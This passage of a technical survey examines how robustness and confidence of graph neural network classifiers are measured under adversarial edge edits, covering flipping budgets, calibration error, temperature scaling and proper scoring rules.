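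Whether keeping the old label is a fault depends on what the label means. The reference classifier treats the attacker's links as if the node had acquired them naturally. But false citations don't change what a paper is about, so a classifier is correct to ignore them. The argument that keeping the old label is a fault is stronger when a node's links reflect its behaviour. If an attacker takes over an ordinary social media account and uses it maliciously, the correct label changes, and a classifier that still gives the old one a large margin fails to detect the attack.

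### Measuring the flipping budget directly

MiBTack estimates a node's flipping budget by repeatedly adjusting the number of edits it allows. It uses projected gradient descent to search for the most damaging links within the current budget. It lowers the budget by at least one if the node flips and raises it otherwise. By crossing the decision boundary many times, it settles on a small set of edits that is just enough to flip the node.

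MiBTack used an average of 1.3 edges per target for a GCN on Cora, 1.4 on PubMed, 1.8 on Citeseer and 7.8 on Polblogs, a much denser graph. These averages are upper limits on the number of edges needed, because a better search might find a smaller set. On Citeseer, MiBTack used 444 edges for its 250 targets, while another attack in the same comparison used 438. Exact verifiers avoid this problem when they are fast enough to run.

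Attacks can rank differently by flipping budget than by the margins they leave. On Polblogs, PR-BCD with a budget equal to each target's degree lowered the margins most but left some targets unflipped. MiBTack flipped every target but left their margins closer to zero than the other successful attacks did. A barely flipped prediction may flip back after retraining, so for poisoning, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues push the margin further below zero, which requires changing more edges.

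Accuracy across several budgets summarises the same information for a whole set of targets, but doesn't identify which nodes are fragile. If every attack is optimal and has its own budget, accuracy at budget $k$ is the share of nodes that need more than $k$ edits. Adding up the accuracies at budgets 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the average flipping budget. For example, accuracies of 80%, 35%, 10% and 0% add up to an average of 1.25 edits.

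For global attacks, all nodes share one budget, so the sum no longer has this meaning. The curve is still useful because models can change places along it. Geisler and colleagues computed PGD attacks on an ordinary GCN for Cora-ML, using the tanh margin, and applied them to other models:

| Model | No edits | 1% of edges | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN with a smoothed graph | 84.2% | 80.8% | 74.0% | 67.9% | 56.7% |
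| PPRGo, based on PageRank | 82.6% | 80.0% | 74.8% | 70.4% | 63.2% |
| PPRGo with a robust average | 82.1% | 81.1% | 78.7% | 76.9% | 73.9% |

With a budget of 1% of edges, the GCN with a smoothed graph is slightly ahead of ordinary PPRGo, but at 25% it is 6.5 percentage points behind, so testing only one budget would miss the change in ranking. None of the edits targeted these models specifically, so attacks adapted to them could change the results.

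Expected robustness measures how common harmful changes are, whereas the flipping budget is the smallest number of edits that can flip a node. Suppose two nodes in Cora have no links yet, so each has 2,707 possible neighbours. If only one of those neighbours would flip the first node and 1,500 would flip the second, both nodes have a flipping budget of one, but a random new link would flip the first about 0.04% of the time and the second about 55% of the time.

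Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, define a model's vulnerability as the probability that its output moves by more than $\sigma$ when the graph or its features change by less than $\varepsilon$. A model is robust in their sense if this probability is at most $\gamma$. For a GCN with $L$ layers and changes to features only, one of their bounds is

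$$\gamma = \frac{\varepsilon\,\hat{w}}{\sigma}\prod_{i=1}^{L}\left\lVert W^{(i)}\right\rVert_\infty$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the largest total weight of the paths of length $L-1$ that start at any one node, and the norms measure the size of the weight matrices. With two layers whose weight matrices each have norm 2, $\hat{w} = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the bound is 0.8. Doubling $\varepsilon$ raises it to 1.6, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Training the weight matrices to have smaller norms tightens the bound, and Abbahaddou and colleagues base their proposed defence on this.

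This measure suits accidental errors better than deliberate attacks. Estimating it from random changes can make a node look safe when one rare edit would flip it, and an attacker would look for that edit. It also describes the model's output as a whole, so it can't replace the margin or the flipping budget for judging a single node.

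## Whether the margin measures confidence

Researchers also read the margin as a sign of how sure the classifier is, so a node with a margin of 0.9 counts as a confident prediction and one with a margin of 0.1 as a doubtful one. Work on uncertainty defines confidence more narrowly, as the probability the model gives to its predicted class, $\hat{p} = \max_c p_c$. This probability doesn't depend on the true label, and it is useful only if it matches how often the model is right.

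### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated classifier is right on a share $p$ of the nodes to which it gives confidence $p$:

$$\Pr(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$$

A model that classifies 100 nodes with a confidence of 0.6 each is underconfident if it gets 75 of them right and overconfident if it gets only 50 right.

A single node can't show whether a model is calibrated, because one prediction is either right or wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) therefore sorts the nodes into bins by confidence, usually 10 to 20 bins of equal width, and averages the difference between accuracy and mean confidence:

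$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of nodes in bin $b$. Suppose one bin has 60 nodes with a mean confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the only other bin has 40 nodes with a mean confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.85. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$, or 8%.

A low ECE doesn't make predictions useful. On a graph with three equally common classes, a model that gives every class a probability of 1/3 at every node is right a third of the time. Its ECE is therefore zero, although its predictions give no information about any node's class.

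### Without the true label

Computing the margin $M$ requires the true class, which the user of a classifier doesn't know. The usual replacement is the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is the predicted-label margin on the clean graph. If the prediction is right, $M$ equals this gap. If it is wrong, the true class has at most the second-highest probability, so $M$ is minus the gap or lower. A gap of 0.6 therefore means that $M$ is either 0.6 or between −0.6 and −0.8 (the highest probability can't exceed 0.8 with this gap), and the user can't tell which from the gap alone.

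The classifier may well be right more often on nodes with larger gaps, but measuring how much more often requires labelled nodes. With two classes, a gap of 0.6 means a confidence of 0.8, and a calibrated model would classify 80% of such nodes correctly. With seven classes, the same gap is compatible with any confidence from 0.66 to 0.80.

In *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduce CaGCN, a method that adds a penalty to widen the gap for correct predictions and narrow it for wrong ones. It has to run on labelled validation nodes, because the gap alone doesn't show whether a prediction is correct.

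Even the full set of logits may not be enough. Tae, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *HoTS*, consider nodes that have identical logits but different neighbourhoods. Suppose two papers both have a gap of 0.42, but papers like the first, whose neighbours mostly share its topic, are right 80% of the time, and papers like the second only 55%. No formula that uses only the gap can give both papers the right confidence. Across 18 graphs, the share of a node's neighbours in its own class had a correlation of 0.38 with whether the prediction was right, after controlling for confidence and number of links. (They computed that share from the true labels, so in use one can only estimate it.)

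### What the remaining classes get

The margin uses only two of the class probabilities. With three classes, the margin is 0 for a uniform prediction of 1/3 each, and also for the probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) if the true class is one of the first two.

The margin can differ more from confidence when there are more classes. A model might split its probability for a paper evenly between two of Cora's seven topics, or it might give each topic 1/7. The margin is 0 in both cases if the true topic is one of the two, but the confidence is 0.50 in the first case and 0.14 in the second. Someone checking the paper by hand would need to consider only two topics in the first case, but all seven in the second.

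### The scale of the logits

Dividing every logit by a positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax changes the probabilities but not their order. A temperature below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme, and one above 1 makes them more even. These are the results for logits of 2, 1 and 0 when the first class is the true one:

| Temperature | Probabilities | $M$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
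| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

The predicted class is the same in every row. Lowering the temperature moves the margins of correctly classified nodes towards 1 and those of misclassified nodes towards −1. For a model with accuracy $a$, the mean margin approaches $a - (1-a) = 2a - 1$ at very low temperatures and 0 at very high ones. A model that is right on 80% of nodes can therefore have a mean margin close to 0.6 or close to 0 with the same predictions, depending on the temperature.

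The drop caused by an attack depends on the scale too. Take a two-class model in which an attack lowers a node's logit margin from 2 to 0.5:

| Temperature | $M$ before | $M$ after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

Five models that differed only in temperature would make the same predictions before and after every attack. But the models with the most extreme and the most even probabilities would look the most robust, because their $M$ would fall the least. The logit margin doesn't solve this problem. Its fall is inversely proportional to the temperature, so the model with the smallest logits always looks best.

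Ordinary training choices can change the scale. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*, study weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. They show that, in one training step, weight decay on the last layer acts like a temperature of

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 - \eta\lambda}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With common settings of 0.01 and 0.0005, $\tau$ is 1.000005, and 200 such steps multiply to only about 1.001. The formula alone therefore can't explain a large effect.

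Their argument about where training ends up is stronger. For fixed node representations, they prove that a weaker penalty never brings the classes' weight vectors closer together on average. Vectors that are further apart tend to produce larger differences between logits. On Cora, reducing weight decay in only the last layer improved calibration more than reducing it throughout the network, and reducing it throughout also lowered accuracy.

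A difference in mean margin between two models may come from their weight decay rather than from anything they learned about the graph. The same problem affects poisoning tests, because a model retrained on the changed graph may settle at a different logit scale. Retraining on the clean graph as a control removes the part of this difference that comes from training, but not a change in scale caused by the edits, which can move every margin without changing any prediction.

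### The margin doesn't reward honest probabilities

Suppose that, among nodes that the classifier cannot distinguish, a share $q_c$ belongs to class $c$. The correct predicted probabilities for such a node are then $p_c = q_c$. A scoring rule is proper if these probabilities give the best expected score. The margin is not a proper scoring rule.

Let $a$ be the class with the highest predicted probability and $g$ its lead over the runner-up. If the true class is $a$, which happens with probability $q_a$, the margin is $g$. If it is any other class $c$, the margin is $p_c - p_a$. This is at most $-g$, because no other class has a higher probability than the runner-up. The expected margin is therefore

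$$\mathbb{E}[M] \;\le\; q_a\,g - (1 - q_a)\,g \;=\; (2q_a - 1)\,g$$

Since $g$ lies between 0 and 1, there are two cases:

- If one class has a true probability above 1/2, the best possible expected margin is $2q_a - 1$ with that class as $a$. Only $g = 1$ achieves it, which means giving the class a probability of 1. Putting any other class first gives an expected margin of at most 0.
- If no class has a true probability above 1/2, the expected margin can't be positive. A uniform prediction always has a margin of 0, so nothing beats it.

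A model that maximised its expected margin would therefore assign probability 1 to a class that is correct 51% of the time, but would give every class equal probability if the most likely one were correct 49% of the time. The logit margin is worse in the first case because its expected value has no upper limit.

Log loss and the Brier score are both proper. Log loss is $-\ln p_y$, the quantity that cross-entropy training minimises. The Brier score is the sum over classes of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Their expected values are

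$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln p_y] = -\sum_c q_c \ln q_c + \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Brier}] = \sum_c q_c(1 - q_c) + \sum_c (p_c - q_c)^2$$

In each line, the first sum doesn't depend on the prediction. The second sum is never negative and is zero only when $p = q$, so the honest prediction has the lowest expected loss.

| True probabilities | Prediction | Expected $M$ (higher is better) | Log loss (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
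|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | Honest | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| | Certain of the first class | 0.20 | Infinite | 0.80 |
| | Uniform | 0 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | Honest | −0.04 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| | Certain of the first class | −0.10 | Infinite | 1.10 |
| | Uniform | 0 | 1.10 | 0.67 |

This is a reason not to choose between models or defences by their mean margin, since that would favour exaggerated probabilities wherever one class is more likely than not. The problem doesn't affect the margin's use as an attack loss, because an attacker doesn't need accurate probabilities.

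### How well calibrated GNNs are

In 2021, Wang and colleagues found that GNNs were underconfident, unlike modern image classifiers, which tend to be overconfident. They trained a GCN and a graph attention network on Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and a larger version of Cora, then sorted the nodes into 20 confidence bins. On all four graphs, accuracy was higher than confidence in most bins, and many correct predictions had low confidence.

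In tests by Tae and colleagues, an uncalibrated GCN on Cora had a large expected calibration error (ECE) of 21.5%. Many small margins in published tests on Cora may therefore belong to predictions that are right more often than their probabilities suggest.

Underconfidence varies across a graph. In *WATS*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that nodes with few links tend to be underconfident, more so on Citeseer than on PubMed. In *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared all the nodes in PubMed with the quarter that have the most links. The model was underconfident overall, but its most confident predictions in the well-connected quarter were overconfident. The calibration methods they tested raised confidence everywhere, which made calibration worse for the well-connected nodes. A node with two links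 and a node with fifty can therefore have the same margin but different chances of being classified correctly.

The standard correction is to fit one temperature on labelled validation nodes by minimising log loss. CaGCN and several later methods give each node its own temperature instead. HoTS, published in September 2026, uses the formula

$$T_i = T_{\text{base}} + \frac{\beta\sqrt{2K\ln K\,(1 - e_i)}}{(|\tilde{h}_i| + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}$$

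Here $e_i$ is the entropy of the node's probabilities, scaled so that a uniform prediction has $e_i = 1$. The term $\tilde{h}_i$ estimates how much more often the node's neighbours share its class than they would by chance. The method fits $T_{\text{base}}$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Concentrated probabilities raise a node's temperature, and neighbours of the same class lower it.

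Tae and colleagues tested this on 18 datasets with two kinds of GNN:

| Method | Mean ECE |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 11.43% |
| One temperature for all nodes | 6.04% |
| HoTS without the neighbour term | 4.83% |
| HoTS | 4.79% |

A single temperature accounts for about four fifths of the total improvement, and the entropy term accounts for most of the rest. A node's neighbourhood clearly affects how reliable its prediction is, but the information about neighbours in this formula lowers the mean by only 0.04 points.

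The ranking of methods differs between papers, so one table is not enough to establish it. WATS, which computes temperatures from the graph structure around each node, had the lowest ECE in its own paper. In the HoTS comparison, its mean ECE was 7.11%, higher than that of a single temperature.

### Calibration after the graph changes

A temperature that suits the clean graph may not suit the changed one. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, works out the error for a simple linear GNN on artificial graphs with two classes. Suppose the model is calibrated on a graph where a share $h_s$ of links join nodes of the same class, and then runs on a graph where that share is $h_t$. A prediction that leads by $t$ logits has a confidence of $\sigma(t)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, but it is right with probability $\sigma(\kappa t)$, with

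$$\kappa = \frac{(2h_t - 1)\,\big(1 + 4h_s(1-h_s)\rho\big)}{(2h_s - 1)\,\big(1 + 4h_t(1-h_t)\rho\big)}$$

The parameter $\rho$ is the strength of the class signal in the features relative to noise. With $\rho = 1$, a fall in same-class links from 80% to 65% gives $\kappa \approx 0.43$. A prediction whose top logit leads by 2 then has a confidence of 88% but is right only 70% of the time. Dividing the logits by a temperature of $1/\kappa \approx 2.3$ corrects this and lowers the gap between the top two class probabilities from 0.76 to 0.40.

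Attacks often add links between nodes of different classes, so this formula suggests that they push a model towards overconfidence. But the formula assumes that nodes have many links and that the whole graph changes in the same way, while a local attack changes the links of one node.

On minesweeper, a real benchmark graph, randomly rewiring 75% of the edges raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 7% to 14%. After Bahi fitted a new temperature using labels from the changed graph, ECE was 3% or lower on all five graphs in the test. The correction was unreliable without such labels, which the owner of an attacked system usually lacks. On a graph of Amazon products with noise added to the features, the label-free method estimated accuracy at 81% when it was actually 38%, and raised ECE from 8.5% to 43.2%.

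Some attacks cause miscalibration that no temperature can remove. Confidence in the predicted class can't be lower than $1/K$, which is 14% with seven classes. In 2018, Nettack left the GCN with only 1% of its targets classified correctly on Cora-ML, so the ECE on those targets would be at least 13% at any temperature.

### Attacks on confidence alone

One of the calibration attacks by Dang and colleagues is meant to make the model as unsure as possible without changing the predicted class. Its simplest form minimises the gap between the top two classes. This doesn't necessarily minimise confidence, because with $K$ classes, a gap of zero is compatible with any confidence from $1/K$ to $1/2$.

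The top-two gap can be close to zero at very different levels of ECE. Suppose a model gets 85% of nodes right on a graph with seven classes. An attack that left every node almost tied between two classes, with a confidence near 0.5, would give an ECE of about 35%. An attack that made every prediction almost uniform would give an ECE of about 71%.

Closing the gap also makes further progress difficult, because once the two leading classes are nearly tied, the next edit can easily swap them and break the rule that the label must stay the same. In one test, gap-closing succeeded on 76 of 100 targets and lowered confidence by 0.29 on average. An improved attack that pushes the probabilities towards uniform succeeded on all 100 and lowered confidence by 0.36. Random changes to the target's links also left all 100 labels unchanged and lowered confidence by 0.24, which means much of the drop didn't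 require carefully chosen edits.

These are the ECEs for a GCN calibrated with one temperature, when the attacker could change only the target's own links:

| Graph | Clean | Gap-closing | Uniform objective only | Full improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| Cora-ML | 1.6% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| Citeseer | 4.7% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 10.0% |
| PubMed | 5.5% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 13.5% |

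The clean values come from the paper's separate test of overconfidence attacks, so they may be from different runs. On Cora, changing the objective accounts for most of the difference between gap-closing and the full attack. On PubMed, changing the objective has no effect, and the whole increase comes from a better search for edits.

The opposite attack pushes the predicted class's probability towards 1. It raised ECE from 4.5% to 7.0% on Cora but lowered it from 4.7% to 4.1% on Citeseer, perhaps because the model was already underconfident on Citeseer. The attack moves correctly classified nodes towards a margin of 1 and misclassified ones towards −1. If most targets are correctly classified, their mean margin rises, and a researcher who treats a high mean margin as a sign of robustness would conclude that the attack had improved the model.

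Dang and colleagues also argue that more accurate models are more vulnerable to both attacks. This makes sense for underconfidence, since the largest possible ECE is the accuracy minus $1/K$. But their formula for overconfidence can't be right, because it gives an error of 6/7 for a seven-class model that is always correct and always certain, even though such a model is perfectly calibrated. With ordinary ECE, a model that is certain at every node has an error of one minus its accuracy, so more accurate models have a smaller error.

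### Comparisons that still work, and checks to add

Comparing a fixed model's margins on the same nodes before and after the edits avoids most of these problems. In an evasion test, the weights and the temperature stay the same, so only the edits can change a node's margin. The temperature doesn't affect the sign of the margin.

A change in $m$ also has the same direction at every temperature, but a change in $M$ may not when there are more than two classes. For example, suppose an attack moved a node from the probabilities of the first seven-topic paper in the earlier comparison (0.50 for the true class, 0.30 and 0.20 for two others) to those of the second (0.28 for the true class, 0.12 for each other class). $M$ would fall from 0.20 to 0.16, but at a temperature of 1/3 it would rise from 0.61 to 0.63. Because $m$ would rise at every temperature, reporting both margins would reveal such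 cases.

To compare models, researchers should fit a temperature for each one on the same validation nodes, then report margins with and without temperature scaling. In an evasion test, they should keep the temperature fitted on the clean graph fixed during the attack. In a poisoning test, they need to fit a new temperature for each retrained model. A single temperature per model is the simplest choice, because methods such as CaGCN and HoTS calculate temperatures from the graph, so an attacker's edits could change a node's temperature as well as its logits.

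The calibrator must also not change the predicted class. In 360 experiments by Tae and colleagues, scaling with a single temperature and HoTS never changed a prediction. Vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately, changed at least one prediction in 96% of the experiments, and GETS, which combines several graph-based calibrators, did so in 99%. Either of these two methods could therefore change the sign of a margin, which would change the adversarial accuracy.

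Estimating expected calibration error (ECE) requires a large random sample of test nodes. The usual 40 or 50 attack targets are unsuitable because researchers choose nodes that a model classifies correctly. If that model is the one under test, its accuracy on these nodes in the clean graph is always 100%, so ECE equals one minus the mean confidence, however well calibrated the model is. The sample is also too small to divide into confidence bins. In a bin of three nodes with a confidence of 0.7, a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy would differ from its confidence by about 21 points on average, by chance alone.

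Log loss and the Brier score don't need bins, so they can score each target before and after the attack. They can also rank methods differently from ECE. Huang (2026), in *Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation*, calls binned ECE noisy and biased and reports all three measures. On four graphs held out for a final test, Huang's method ranked first on log loss and the Brier score, but its average rank on ECE was about eighth of 13.
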